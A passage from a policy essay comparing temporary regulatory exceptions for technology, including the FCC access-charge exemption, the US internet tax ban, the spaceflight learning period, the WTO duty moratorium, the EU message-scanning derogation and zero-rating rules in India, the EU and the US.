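The same 1983 order exempted some resellers, companies that bought long-distance service in bulk and sold it as ordinary calls. Resellers of WATS, a bulk calling service, had been paying local business rates, as the data companies had, and faced the same jump in costs. Private-line resellers that already paid carrier-type charges had to keep paying them.

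In January 1986 the FCC opened a proceeding titled *Amendment of the rules concerning access charges affecting WATSlines* (1986). By 21 March it had ended the exemption for resellers of WATS and of ordinary long-distance service, and in August it ended another for certain private-line resellers. The FCC reasoned in *Amendment of Part 69 of the Commission's Rules* (1987) that rate shock had justified only a temporary exemption, and that ending it would make prices fairer and more rational. The commission used almost the same words about data companies the following year, but did not end their exemption.

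The same agency gave two industries relief in one decision, for the same reason, and later found that the reason no longer applied to either. The industries differed in several ways.

The plainest difference between resellers and data companies is what they sold. Resellers offered telephone calls in competition with carriers that paid the charge, so the unfairness was easy to see and the carriers had a motive to complain. Several parties argued in 1987 that data companies also used the network differently, but the commission declined to settle that point in 1988. A later decision fits the same pattern: in 2004 the commission refused AT&T's request to exempt long-distance calls that it carried partly over internet technology, because callers saw them as ordinary phone calls.

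Timing also mattered, because Open Network Architecture and the court's ruling directly concerned data companies, and the resellers' case was over before either had taken shape. This explains the delay in 1988 well, but not why the exemption was still in place in 1997.

The third difference is who defended the exemption. Data companies had the support of computer makers, libraries and a federal agency, and under Olson's theory such a coalition should beat millions of scattered callers. That is probably part of the explanation, but the FCC's later accounts of the reseller decision do not record who objected to it, so they don't show whether the resellers had fewer supporters or less persuasive ones.

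### Cheap dial-up and who paid for it

The exemption's claimed benefits are large. According to Oxman, by 1999 more than 6,000 companies offered dial-up access, over 95% of Americans could choose among at least four local providers, and an unlimited account cost about $20 a month. He contrasted this with Britain, where people paid by the minute for the local call to their provider. American internet providers earned over $15 billion in 1998, compared with about $4 billion for European providers.

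The British case suggests that metering discourages use, but it is weaker evidence that the exemption made the American internet grow faster. British users paid by the minute because of how their phone companies priced local calls, whereas the American exemption was from a charge on providers. Many Americans already had flat-rate local calling for unrelated reasons, and Oxman also blames expensive leased lines for Europe's lag. Still, American providers would probably have passed a per-minute charge on to their customers in some form. The FCC wrote only that it was "possible" that the internet would have grown more slowly under access charges.

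Estimates of the cost are rougher still. Next TV reported that the exemption saved internet providers $5 billion to $7 billion a year, when long-distance companies paid about $30 billion in access charges. The saving was therefore roughly a fifth of what the carriers paid. In 1987, Telenet had predicted an effect on minutes of at most 2%. The two figures measure different things, and the later one presumably assumes that people would have stayed online as long if they had been charged by the minute. They would not have, so it overstates what other telephone users lost. Still, the exemption cost little when the commission declined to end it and became expensive as the industry it protected grew. By then, ending it would have raised the bills of tens of millions of people.

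Even people who disliked subsidies had become reluctant to change the exemption. Randolph May of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank, wanted the FCC to deregulate broadband immediately, but he told Next TV that he opposed ending the dial-up exemption because he thought there were better ways to promote broadband than making dial-up more expensive.

The 1988 decision looks more like entrenchment than success. The commission had found that the original reason for the exemption no longer held, but when it met resistance it adopted a new reason, passed over proposals to phase the exemption out by a set date, and closed the proceeding. The 1997 decision is easier to defend on its merits. Charging internet providers a price that the commission itself considered inflated would have been poor policy whether or not they had been exempt before, and a regulator starting fresh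 that year might well have declined to do it. Such a regulator might also have designed a cheaper, cost-based charge for them. The exemption's history probably did matter here, since the commission had little reason to look for such a charge when thousands of companies were built on flat-rate lines.

### A disclosure exemption for small providers

The FCC's other temporary exemption for internet companies had an end date. In 2015, as part of its net neutrality rules, the commission required broadband providers to tell customers more about prices, fees, data limits and performance. It temporarily exempted providers with 100,000 or fewer subscribers and told one of its bureaus to decide by 15 December 2015 whether to keep the exemption.

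On that date the bureau extended it for a year because the government had not finished estimating the paperwork the rule would create. Without that estimate, the bureau could not yet judge the burden on small firms (Federal Register, 2016). It rejected the argument that small providers' customers gained nothing from disclosure. It also refused to raise the limit to 500,000 connections, because this would deprive many more people of the information and the larger firms had presumably started to comply.

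The exemption lapsed in December 2016. Two Republican commissioners, Ajit Pai and Mike O'Rielly, who were about to gain a majority, assured small providers that the FCC would not pursue them, as Cooley's *Pai, O'Rielly Offer Small ISPs Reassurance After Transparency Exemption Disappears* (2016) reported. On 23 February 2017 the new majority voted two to one to restore the exemption for five years, now covering providers with up to 250,000 connections. Kelley Drye's *Pai FCC Restores and Expands Small Carrier Open Internet Transparency Exemption* (2017) adds that the commission made it retroactive to 17 January, when the duties had begun to apply. Only about 20 American providers were above the new limit, according to CircleID's *FCC Rolls Back Net Neutrality Transparency Rules for Smaller ISPs* (2017). Mignon Clyburn dissented, arguing that large companies could now use the exemption for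 subsidiaries under the limit and that the commission had not justified the change.

The expiry made almost no practical difference, because a promise not to enforce the rules covered the gap until the votes changed. The exemption then became moot before its five-year term ended, because the commission repealed the underlying disclosure duties at the end of 2017.

When the FCC brought net neutrality back in 2024, it again temporarily exempted providers with up to 100,000 subscribers from some of the disclosure duties. This time it added "(with the potential to become permanent)" and left that decision to the same bureau. The duties never took effect. The commission had postponed the amended disclosure rule indefinitely, as JD Supra (2024) noted, while most of the order was to take effect in July. In August the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold (*In re*, 2024),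 and in January 2025 it struck the order down. That ended the exemption before the bureau could make it permanent.

Industry lobbying may have influenced the 2017 vote, but the sequence matches changes in the commission's majority more closely than any growing dependence on the exemption. The exemption kept changing, so small providers had little time to come to rely on it.

### The limits of a single record

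An agency's orders give the reasons it was prepared to defend in court. The FCC's orders clearly show that its reasons for the exemption changed and when, which is more than most accounts offer. They don't show how much the letters and filings of 1987 influenced the commissioners, who were unlikely to write that they had given in to pressure.

The FCC exempted at least three groups in 1983: the data companies, certain resellers, and "sharers", organisations that pooled the cost of a line. The resellers lost their exemption within three years, the data companies kept theirs, and the FCC was still reviewing the sharers' position at the end of 1987. Three cases are too few to estimate how often exemptions last, but anyone who knows only about the internet would count just the one that became permanent.

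## Four exceptions with expiry dates and their renewals

The FCC's 1983 exemption had no end date. Four exceptions that did have one show what lawmakers do when the date arrives.

| Exception | Adopted | First end date | Renewals | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on new state taxes on internet access | October 1998 | October 2001 | To November 2003, November 2007 and November 2014, then five short ones in 2014 and 2015 | Permanent since February 2016 |
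| US bar on safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft | December 2004 | 2012 | To October 2015, October 2023, January 2024, March 2024, May 2024, January 2025 and January 2028 | In force until 1 January 2028 |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions | May 1998 | The 1999 ministerial conference | In 2001, 2004, 2005, 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024 | Lapsed since 30 March 2026 |
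| EU permission to scan messages for child abuse material | July 2021 | August 2024 | To April 2026; lapsed; new law in July 2026 | In force until 3 April 2028 |

### Taxes on internet access

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Supporters of a federal pause on state AI laws now cite it as a precedent. The act also set up a commission to study the taxation of electronic commerce, and the moratorium was meant to give the commission time to do so. The commission reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. The moratorium still had 18 months to run, but the commission no longer needed the time.

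Congress renewed the ban in 2001 for two years. In September 2003 the House voted to make it permanent. Mark (2003), in *Think Tank*, reported one research group's objection that a permanent ban would cost states an unknown sum and favour people who could afford high-speed service. The Senate had not agreed by 1 November 2003, so the ban lapsed for 13 months. In December 2004 Congress extended it to 2007 and backdated the extension to cover the gap.

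The 2004 law also ordered a study of the moratorium's effects on state revenue and on broadband (The Tax Adviser, 2015). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that it had found at most weak evidence that taxing access reduced broadband adoption. Congress then debated whether to make the ban permanent, renew it or let it end, and after months of hearings extended it for seven years in October 2007. This was probably the moratorium's most thorough review, and it led to the longest renewal.

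The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* counts eight temporary extensions. The last five were provisions in the spending bills of 2014 and 2015, and one added only about six weeks. By then the arguments had changed. According to an earlier edition (2015), supporters said that the ban worked as a subsidy that brought more people online and that it spared businesses paperwork. Opponents objected that it led to unequal taxes on similar services, cost states revenue and intruded on their control of their own taxes. Neither of the supporters' arguments depends on the internet being new, so both were arguments for a permanent ban.

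Congress made the ban on internet access taxes permanent in February 2016, as part of a trade law that Schreiber says passed the Senate by 75 votes to 20. Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) quotes the operative clause, which deletes the moratorium's start and end dates. The Congressional Research Service judges that the ban probably helps people on lower incomes buy access, but probably also wastes some money because it covers everyone.

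A grandfather clause in the 1998 act let states keep taxing internet access if they had imposed and enforced the tax before 1 October 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* explains. Six states still taxed access in 2016, and Congress gave them until 30 June 2020 to stop. Bloomberg Tax's *$1 Billion in Taxes on Internet Access Set to Vanish in July* (2020) estimated their combined loss at nearly $1 billion in the first year, about half of it in Texas. The clause expired on schedule, even though the coronavirus pandemic was straining state budgets.

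These six governments had relied on the money for over 20 years, and each had far more at stake than any internet subscriber. Under Olson's theory they should have been hard to beat, but most members of Congress came from states that would lose nothing, and the four-year notice gave the six time to adjust. In 1988 the FCC had turned down a similar phase-out for the telephone-charge exemption.

### Safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft

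In 2004 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) power to regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, and in the same law barred it from using most of that power for eight years. Congress called this a "learning period", meant to let a young industry develop with fewer burdens. The FAA may still act against a design or practice that has caused a death or serious injury, or a high risk of one. Companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle.

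For most of the period there were few crewed flights to learn from. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 15 crewed commercial flights from 2004 to 2020, and 27 from January 2021 to June 2024. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) counts one crewed operation in 2020 and 12 in 2023, when crewed operations made up about 10% of all commercial space operations. The extensions of 2012 and 2015 were therefore consistent with the original reason for the exception. In 2014, a Virgin Galactic vehicle broke up during a test flight, killing a pilot. The FAA could have responded with new rules but did not, and the accident investigators had not recommended any.

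The 2015 extension ran for eight years, and Congress required a series of reports on whether the industry and the FAA were ready for regulation. The FAA published its readiness indicators in 2017 and later admitted that they lacked specific, measurable metrics. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the independent assessment Congress had ordered and criticised the indicators in 2023 for the same reason. It still recommended letting the learning period expire and did not find that the period had helped companies develop voluntary safety standards. In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that it "believes both the industry and the agency are ready" to move to a new safety framework.

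The companies disagreed. The operators on the FAA's advisory committee, which included every firm flying people from the United States, unanimously called the learning period crucial. The committee said regulation should wait until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A SpaceX executive argued that premature rules could freeze designs and slow the work that would make flights safer. Some operators also feared rules would force them to reveal trade secrets, though RAND found no quantifiable evidence for this.

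Congress sided with the companies. Between late 2023 and May 2024 it postponed the expiry date four times in funding and aviation bills, and in December 2024 it added three years in the annual defence bill. This time it asked for no new reports. In April 2025 a second committee, which the FAA had set up to advise on future rules, reported that the industry "remains in an early development phase" and that there was no urgent need for a new framework.

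The moratorium has helped keep the FAA unready. FAA officials told GAO that they could not hire staff for duties the agency had no legal authority to carry out. They also gave priority to work within their current powers, which was one reason they took nine years to update their safety guidance. Some of the companies' doubts about the agency concern this lack of staff and experience. Voluntary standards also developed slowly. The main standards committee had published one standard specific to the safety of people aboard before October 2023, and three more that autumn. FAA officials and operators blamed the pace partly on the agency's limited involvement. The 2025 committee thought the pace might simply reflect the industry's small size.

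The safety record can't settle the dispute either. By April 2025, one of 36 suborbital flights had ended in a death or serious injury, a rate of 2.8%, and none of the orbital flights had. The suborbital rate is far worse than that of airline travel, but no paying passenger or government astronaut has died, and a rate based on one accident could easily be far off.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), Congress has to choose between another extension and letting the bar lapse on 1 January 2028. Even if it lapses, rules will not follow at once, because the FAA had expected to take about five years from the start of its rulemaking committee to a final rule, and the committee took two of them. If the remaining work takes three years and the FAA starts drafting in 2028, the rules would arrive in about 2031. The agency will also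 start drafting without a formal channel for industry advice, since it abolished its standing advisory committee in 2025 and the rulemaking committee has finished its work.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

In May 1998, WTO members declared that they would continue not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. Later that year they began a work programme to study electronic commerce, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* describes. Ministers usually renewed the moratorium in the same decision that extended the work programme. The stated reason for the moratorium therefore lasted as long as members kept studying, and no finding could end it.

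India and South Africa led years of criticism of the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, arguing that governments lose revenue when goods that once crossed borders on discs arrive as files. But *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), from the Canadian think tank IISD, describes regular renewals from 1998 until the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, where the moratorium expired on 30 March 2026. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this the first expiry since 1998, although the Seattle conference of 1999 also collapsed without a renewal, and ministers did not agree on one until 2001.

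At Yaoundé, 164 WTO members accepted an extension of the moratorium to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it, according to the US trade office's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Two objections were enough because WTO decisions of this kind need consensus. Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to a disagreement over the length of the extension.

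The United States had sought a permanent ban on digital duties at Yaoundé. Icso (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says American business pushed for one too. Third World Network, which is critical of Washington's trade policy, blames the failure largely on the demand for permanence. IISD adds that members had made a separate WTO reform agenda conditional on a deal over the duties. Earlier renewals had typically lasted about two years, so even the compromise would have more than doubled the usual term. Supporters might well have obtained another two years had they asked only for that, though that can't be known.

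Members sent the question back to Geneva, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the moratorium was still lapsed after their October 2026 meeting. A smaller group is going ahead with its own treaty. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* describes it as a 2024 agreement on electronic commerce that includes a ban on such duties, so the exception continues for its members in a new legal form. By July 2026, the treaty had 67 participants, and the US, Brazil, India and Pakistan had questioned its WTO status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*.

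The United States was among those doubters even though it wants a ban on digital duties. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States criticised the WTO's director-general in October for accepting the treaty for deposit, while the EU defended her. Despite the lapse, a government that wants a duty still has to introduce it, which many bilateral and regional trade agreements forbid.

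### Scanning private messages

The European exception began with a change in definitions that brought webmail and messaging apps under EU rules on the confidentiality of communications in December 2020. Some providers had been voluntarily scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse, and the change left them without a legal basis for doing so. In July 2021 the EU lifted the relevant duties until August 2024 while it worked on a permanent law. The European Commission proposed that law in May 2022, and negotiators have still not agreed on it. In February 2024, Agence Europe reported a deal to extend the exception to 3 April 2026.

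The Commission asked for two more years on 19 December 2025, 15 weeks before the exception was due to end. It said the permanent law needed that time, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament voted by 458 to 103 for a narrower exception lasting only until August 2027. National governments backed the Commission's text without changes, and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that talks broke down over the scope five days after the Parliament's vote.

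On 26 March the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that investigations would suffer, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi instead blamed the governments and the Commission for refusing any added safeguards. The exception lapsed on 3 April.

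National governments then revived it. Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) reported concerns that this could derail the talks on the permanent law. The governments adopted their own version on 2 July, which moved the proposal to a second reading. At that stage the Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members (360 at the time) to reject or amend a text. If it does neither, the governments' version becomes law.

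On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text and 276 voted to keep it, leaving rejection 46 votes short, as the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records. EDRi's *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* objects that absent members in effect counted as supporters. Opponents did better with amendments. CADE's *European Parliament moves to exclude encrypted chats from voluntary message scanning* says two passed, with 369 and 362 votes, excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from the exception. The governments accepted this, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the final adoption on 23 July.

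The result, the European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), runs until April 2028. Its preamble states that providers' earlier use of scanning cannot by itself justify limiting people's privacy. Yet providers that were already scanning have eight months before they must meet two of the law's conditions on consulting data-protection authorities. Providers cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages on their servers, so the new exclusion mainly rules out scanning on users' own devices.

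*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators on the permanent law have provisionally left encrypted messages out of that law as well. They still disagree about whether providers may look for new images and for adults grooming children, and about whether a judge must approve searches of specific users. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the interim law stays in force until 2028.

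### What the end dates forced

The companies most directly affected led the campaign for the spaceflight extensions. The United States and its business lobby were the main advocates in the WTO. The Commission and national governments were the main advocates in the EU, with support from Europol and child-protection groups. The American tax ban benefited every internet subscriber as well as the providers, and a tax cut for voters is easy to renew. Broad support did not guarantee renewal, since the WTO moratorium lapsed even though nearly every member supported it.

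The method of renewal explains more. Congress could put a tax or spaceflight extension into a spending or defence bill that it had to pass anyway. Neither the EU exception nor the WTO moratorium could be attached to anything similar. Each renewal needed the consent of someone who objected to its terms, and in 2026 the objectors refused. In the WTO, bundling had the opposite effect, because members had tied other business to the moratorium and both failed when the deal did.

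Some of the reasons also held up better than others. The EU's original reason still applied in 2026 because there was no permanent law, but the institutions that renewed the exception were also responsible for the delay in passing one. The spaceflight reason is the most open to dispute of the four, because a learning period needs a test for when enough has been learned, and neither Congress nor the FAA ever set one. The tax ban's first reason stopped applying in 2000, and its supporters replaced it with others.

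Expiry dates forced a real review in the EU in 2026, which narrowed the exception. They also prompted careful studies in the two American cases, but Congress then acted against much of what the studies found. It extended the tax ban for seven years after its auditors had found little benefit to broadband, and it kept the spaceflight bar after both the FAA and RAND had recommended moving on from it. Entrenchment would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove entrenchment. Members of Congress may have valued untaxed internet access for its own sake, and the spaceflight industry is still small, with 12 crewed operations in a year.

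Some lapses were reversed. Congress restored the tax ban retroactively after 13 months, and the EU restored its exception in a narrower form after about 16 weeks. The WTO moratorium is still lapsed after eight months, and reviving it takes the same consensus that its supporters failed to reach in March. In the EU, the second-reading rule made reviving the exception easier than renewing it. Its supporters won in July with fewer votes than their opponents, after losing in March, when they needed more.

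## Zero-rating and Free Basics compared across countries

From 2014 onwards, mobile operators in dozens of countries gave customers free access to a small set of websites through a Facebook programme called Free Basics. India banned the pricing behind it after a year, and Egypt stopped the service after about two months, but it still runs in many other countries. European operators sold plans with free data for music, video or chat apps until the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that such plans were illegal. The reversals in India and the EU show that exceptions for technology can be undone.

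Zero-rating fits the definition of a temporary exception only loosely, since hardly any regulator formally exempted it from a rule. India, the EU and the United States all had rules against some kinds of unequal treatment by telecoms operators. Their regulators let zero-rating continue while they judged offers one by one or postponed a decision. This was closest to non-enforcement, with no end date.

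### How an operator leaves an app off the meter

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, regardless of its sender or content. Net neutrality rules usually forbid providers from blocking or slowing particular sites, or from selling faster delivery. Zero-rating changes the price of data and need not involve any of these practices, so regulators disagreed for years about whether their rules covered it.

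On an ordinary plan, the operator counts all the data a phone sends and receives against a monthly allowance. To zero-rate an app, it has to recognise that app's traffic and leave it out of the count. It can recognise the traffic by the addresses of the app's servers, or by the server name that a phone normally sends unencrypted when it opens a connection. *Zero-Rating, One Big Mess* (2024), a technical study of European operators, found that Facebook and its Messenger app use largely the same servers, so an operator would presumably struggle to exempt one and charge for the other. Most operators excluded advertisements and outside content from their offers, and often voice and video calls too, so a customer with zero-rated Facebook could still use up her allowance on it.

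Sometimes the operator pays for the free data to attract customers, and sometimes the app's owner pays. Either way, the offer is valuable only if customers' ordinary data is limited. Zero-rated music streaming adds nothing to an unlimited plan, so an operator that competes on zero-rating has a reason to keep its data allowances small.

### How Free Basics chose and carried sites

Facebook launched the service in Zambia in July 2014 as Internet.org, with only a few sites. Some Indian start-ups withdrew in April 2015 in protest at Facebook's power to choose which sites to include. In May Facebook announced that developers could submit their own sites, and in September it renamed the app Free Basics. By then the service ran in 19 countries, and Facebook's *Update to Internet.org Free Basic Services* (2015) announced more than 60 additions to the catalogue.

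Facebook's *Participation Guidelines* barred sites on Free Basics from offering internet calls, video, file transfers or photos larger than 200 KB. Sites also had to work without JavaScript, the programming language that most modern websites depend on. These limits kept costs down for operators, who gave the data away, and let the service run on basic phones. The ban on internet calls also excluded a competitor to the calls that operators sell.

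All Free Basics traffic passed through Facebook's servers, which acted as a proxy. Facebook's *Technical Guidelines* explains that this gave operators one standard stream of traffic to identify and not charge for. The sites stayed on their owners' servers, but when people used Free Basics in a phone's browser, Facebook's servers briefly decrypted the traffic. Facebook wrote that it kept only the name of the site, the amount of data and encrypted cookies.

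Complaints about gatekeeping continued after the platform opened. Kokalitcheva (2015) reported criticism that the new submission process still left too much control with Facebook, whose team reviewed every application. According to Facebook's *Free Basics*, a Q&A page for applicants, a reply could take eight to ten weeks. Human Rights Research Center's *The Cost of Meta's Free Basics* (2026) describes a main page in Kenya that featured mostly foreign services such as AccuWeather, BBC News and ESPN. It also recounts a 2022 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that faults in the system had led to charges for data people thought was free. These charges rose from $1.3 million to about $7.8 million a month over about a year.

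The ban on scripts became more of a problem as websites came to need JavaScript even to display their content, according to Facebook's *Implementing a secure web-based proxy service for Discover*. Facebook's engineers designed a later app, Discover, to get around such limits.

### The access argument and its evidence

The best reason to tolerate zero-rating is that it helps people who cannot afford a data plan. A ban takes away the few sites they can use for free and may leave them with no internet at all. Facebook also presented Free Basics as a first step, hoping that people who saw the benefits of being online would "ultimately become paying users".

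India's regulator questioned whether free access to a few sites would lead people to pay for data, since it was unclear how this would help those who are offline because data costs too much. The objection is a good one for the very poor, but some people stay offline because they don't see the point of the internet, and a free sample could persuade them to pay.

The Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed mobile internet users in eight countries. About one in ten had ever used a zero-rated service, and the large majority of those people had been online before they tried it. This suggests that zero-rating was a minor route to the internet in those countries. Even so, many people in a large country could have first got online this way, and a one-time survey can't show how many of them would otherwise have stayed offline.

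Fortune (2016) quotes an analyst's estimate that Free Basics had 1 million users in India before its suspension, when 252 million Indians had internet access. That was about 0.4% of the country's internet users. The service had run for only ten months, with a single operator, so there was little time to judge its success.

Critics also feared that people would mistake the free sites for the whole internet. In surveys reported in 2015, 65% of Nigerians and 61% of Indonesians agreed that "Facebook is the Internet", compared with 5% of Americans. These answers may partly reflect how people use the word "internet", and they do not isolate the effect of zero-rating. But 11% of Indonesian Facebook users said they did not use the internet, so at least some of them were confused.

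### India's ban

Free Basics arrived in India in February 2015 through the operator Reliance Communications. By then, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had mostly let operators set their own prices, but its 1999 tariff order forbade them to discriminate between subscribers of the same class, and their licences required unrestricted access to lawful content.

TRAI opened a consultation on 9 December 2015, asking whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for data depending on the site or app. Reliance Communications suspended Free Basics that month at TRAI's request. Facebook campaigned for its users to write in support, and TRAI complained that Facebook had not passed on the consultation's four questions. Most of the individual comments did not address those questions. TRAI also received responses from 15 service providers, eight of their associations and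 42 other organisations, and held a public discussion on 21 January 2016.

On 8 February 2016, 61 days after its consultation opened, TRAI banned zero-rating. The *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* forbids operators to vary the price of data according to content, or to use arrangements with the same effect, such as refunds. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India three days later.

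TRAI reasoned that an operator controls only one edge of the internet and depends on many other networks to deliver data, so it should not set prices for content that others help to carry. It also argued that large companies would be better placed than start-ups to get onto the free lists, and that clearer information for customers would not solve the problem, because people have to use the internet before they can judge what they are missing. TRAI thought the danger was greater in India than in rich countries because most Indians were not yet online, and operators would be shaping their first experience of the internet.

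Operators replied that nobody had shown any harm. They had a point, as TRAI argued about what might happen, and its explanation contains no data on how zero-rated customers behaved. Opponents of zero-rating had urged TRAI to act early, warning that once operators had adopted the practice, regulators might for some time be unable to measure the harm or undo it. Collingridge had described the same difficulty in 1980.

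TRAI rejected judging offers one at a time because companies would not know in advance what was legal, each investigation would take time and money, and well-funded firms would have an advantage over start-ups and users in arguing their cases. Its reasoning drew on the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick.

The ban has a few exceptions. Operators may cut prices for emergency services or during a grave public emergency, but must report the cut within seven working days. Closed networks that don't connect to the internet fall outside the ban unless an operator uses one to evade it. Operators may also give away data that works for the whole internet. Customers who had already bought a zero-rated pack could use it until it ran out, for up to six months. The fine was small, at 50,000 rupees a day up to a maximum of 5 million, but TRAI could also order an operator to withdraw an offer.

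TRAI allowed itself to review the ban after two years but set no expiry date, so the ban stays in force unless somebody changes it. Before February 2016, operators had benefited when nobody acted.

It is hard to tell how the ban affected access, because Reliance Jio's entry would have changed the market with or without it. Jio, a new operator, launched in September 2016 with months of free data for the whole internet, which the regulations permitted, and Indian data prices fell steeply. Still, Indians had options other than Free Basics or no access at all.

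### Five years of tolerance in the EU

The EU adopted its open internet regulation in November 2015 and applied it from 30 April 2016. The text does not mention zero-rating, but two of its provisions could cover it. Article 3(2) lets providers and customers agree on prices and data volumes as long as the agreement doesn't limit users' rights. To apply it, a regulator has to assess how an offer affects users and the market. Article 3(3) requires providers to treat all traffic equally, and a regulator can apply it without assessing those effects.

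Regulators chose the first route. BEREC, the body of Europe's national telecoms regulators, published guidelines on how to assess such offers in 2016 and more detailed ones in June 2020. In a report on EU Monitor, the European Commission recalled that zero-rating had generally been considered legal in 2019. Most member states had such offers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on zero-rating on 15 September 2020, in a case about the Hungarian operator Telenor Magyarország. Telenor let customers keep using certain apps without restriction after their data ran out, while it slowed or blocked everything else. The court held that this broke the equal treatment rule, and that a regulator did not need to study the market to find a violation. It left open whether zero-rating without such restrictions was legal.

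Two German courts had also sent the court questions about two popular offers. Deutsche Telekom's StreamOn gave free data for partners' music and video, but limited all video to 1.7 megabits per second. Vodafone Pass gave free data for groups of apps, but not when customers travelled abroad or shared their connection with another device. The operators' disputes with the German regulator and a consumer group concerned only these restrictions.

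The court had been asked only about the restrictions attached to the offers, but on 2 September 2021 it held that the offers themselves were illegal because they distinguished between kinds of traffic for commercial reasons (Court of Justice of the European Union, *'Zero tariff' options are contrary to the regulation on open internet access*, 2021). The restrictions were therefore illegal too. The regulation had not changed, so in the court's reading zero-rating had been illegal throughout the years in which regulators tolerated it.

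BEREC's new guidelines, published on 9 June 2022, removed both the passages that had treated some zero-rating as potentially acceptable and the steps for judging it case by case. BEREC's *Opinion for the evaluation of the application of the Open Internet Regulation* (2022) explains that the ban also covers operators' own apps and offers that an app's owner pays for. Operators may still vary prices in ways that don't depend on content, for example by making all data free at weekends.

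GSMA, ETNO and GIGAEurope, which represent operators, objected, telling BEREC that zero-rating was active in almost all EU markets and brought significant benefits to consumers. Zero-rating ended anyway, though slowly. The German regulator's order of 28 April 2022 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2022) stopped new sales of both offers from 1 July 2022 and gave the operators until the end of March 2023 to move existing customers to other plans. In autumn 2022, 19 of the 30 countries that answered BEREC's questionnaire still had zero-rating in active contracts, and operators in nine were still selling it.

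The last offers took much longer to end. In May 2024, Poland's regulator told operators to stop selling zero-rated plans within 30 days and to end existing ones within 24 months, the longest a contract could run, so that every contract could expire naturally. By 30 April 2025, only three countries reported possible commercial offers, all left over from older contracts (BEREC, 2025). In June 2026, the Polish regulator reported that operators no longer offered zero-rated services (UKE, 2026). The wind-down had taken almost five years from the court's ruling, nearly as long as zero-rating had been tolerated.

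Some zero-rating remains legal where EU or national law provides for it, for services such as emergency communications and tools that show customers their data use. In January 2026 the Commission proposed moving the open internet rules into a new Digital Networks Act. Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026) describes only limited changes, mainly a power for the Commission to set binding rules on specialised services, which run separately from ordinary internet access. However, *The EU Commission is gutting net neutrality* (2026), from the digital-rights group EDRi, argues that the proposal could create paid fast lanes and weaken independent regulators.

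### What German customers got instead

Germany's regulator predicted that operators would replace zero-rating with larger data allowances. *Econometric analysis of the zero rating ban in Germany*, from the telecoms research institute WIK, tested this prediction with monthly data on the plans of 32 mobile providers. It used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in allowances at the former zero-rating providers with the change at a comparison group over the same period. Anything that raised allowances across the whole market should therefore cancel out.

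Data allowances at the former zero-rating providers rose by about 480 MB on plans costing up to €29.99, 3.5 GB on plans costing €30 to €39.99, and 14.1 GB on more expensive ones. Video at StreamOn's top speed uses about 0.77 GB an hour. The extra data was enough for about 18 hours of this video a month on the most expensive plans and four and a half hours on the middle ones, but less than 40 minutes on the cheapest. Customers who had streamed more than that lost out, and everybody else gained. Based on actual data use, WIK judged that former zero-rating customers were probably no worse off on average.

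The estimate depends on a comparison with two operators, and any other change they made to their plans around the same time would look like an effect of the ban. It also covers only the data included at each price level, not whether customers moved to different plans. Even so, it supports the suspicion that zero-rating had kept ordinary data allowances low. But the gain was smallest for people on the cheapest plans, who matter most to the access argument, although WIK notes that their true gain may be higher.

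### The United States and Britain

The FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules let it judge zero-rating case by case. In January 2017 its staff criticised AT&T and Verizon for zero-rating their own video services. The new chairman, Ajit Pai, withdrew the staff's report three weeks later, and the commission repealed the rules that December.

California passed its own law in 2018, which bans zero-rating that an app's owner pays for and zero-rating that favours some apps over others of the same kind. In March 2021, soon after the state began enforcing the law, AT&T ended its sponsored data programme nationwide. The Daily Dot reported in 2022 that internet providers had dropped their last legal challenge.

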